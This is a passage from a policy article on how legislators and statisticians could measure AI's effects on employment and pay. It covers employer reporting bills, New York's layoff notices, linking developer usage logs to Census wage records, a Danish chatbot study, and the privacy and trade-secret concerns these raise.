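### Asking employers to report job losses

American legislators have concentrated on employers instead. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Hawley and Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired because of it, and how many posts they had left empty. Counting empty posts matters because Anthropic's customers mostly described hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff. Like the voluntary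 Workforce Transparency Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

New York's experience suggests that such reports could be unreliable. In March 2025 the state began asking employers, on the notice they file before a large layoff, whether automation was a cause. Employers filed hundreds of notices in the following months, and none of them answered yes. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but employers also had little to gain by admitting that it had caused any.

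Like the managers Anthropic interviewed, employers would have to guess how many people they would have hired without AI. A reporting law could avoid this by requiring employers to report only facts, such as planned hires, actual hires and spending on AI. Statisticians could then estimate AI's effect on hiring.

### Linking AI use to pay and employment records

The most informative evidence would combine developers' usage records with official records of jobs and earnings. The US Census Bureau already links workers to employers using wage records that states collect for unemployment insurance. It also lets approved researchers analyse confidential data in secure centres. They swear an oath to protect the data and can go to prison for breaking it, and officials check every result before it leaves the centre.

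A developer could send the bureau a list of accounts showing how many times each used AI per month and for what broad type of work. The list would not include conversations. Officials would match the accounts to workers or employers, then replace names and email addresses with codes. Researchers would see only the coded records.

They could then follow the same people over time. Suppose pay rises by 5% a year among heavy users of AI and by 3% among everyone else. Comparing the two averages would suggest that AI adds two percentage points to annual pay growth. But the linked records might show that the heavy users' pay was already rising by 5% a year before they started using AI, in which case there would be no sign that AI had made it rise faster.

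Anders Humlum, one of the economists whom Anthropic thanked in March, and Emilie Vestergaard did something similar in Denmark without any developer's help. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations about their use of chatbots, then linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no significant effect on pay or hours, and its first results ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The study covers the two years after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what newer AI agents have done since. But a statistical agency could repeat it every year, and using developers' logs instead of workers' memories would make the measure of AI use more accurate.

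Privacy is the most serious objection to using the logs. Even without the text of conversations, a record of how often someone used AI for legal or medical questions could be embarrassing, and a leak would affect people who never agreed to take part in research. Asking for consent would reduce that risk but could skew the sample, because people who worry about their employer learning that they use AI would tend to refuse. Results can also reveal information about individuals. If a county has only three court reporters who use AI, two of them could work out the third's pay from the group's average pay, so officials have to suppress figures for very small groups.

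Developers would also worry about trade secrets, since a rival would value a list of their business customers and how much each one uses AI. Federal law already offers strong protection, because agencies can use confidential statistical data only for statistics, not to tax, regulate or prosecute anyone. But the same protection would stop researchers from publishing results that identify a developer. They could estimate AI's general effect on pay, but could not reveal that a particular company's advertised time savings were false. A legislature that wants to check one company's claims would need separate auditors with the power to publish their findings.

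Matching accounts to employers instead of individuals would avoid some of these problems. The developer already knows which companies buy its business product, and the Census Bureau collects data on their hiring and payrolls. Researchers could compare firms before and after they bought AI without learning which employee asked what. They would miss people who use personal accounts at work, and firms that buy AI may differ from those that don't. The comparison would be more convincing if a developer chose by lottery which firms got access first, as OpenAI did with its scientists.

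Government would also have to pay for people who understand both the data and the technology. Equitable Growth's brief urged agencies to recruit technologists and build closer ties with universities. It said agencies need more technical knowledge now that the Supreme Court no longer requires judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress could leave less room for lawsuits by specifying which usage data developers must provide and what researchers may do with it.
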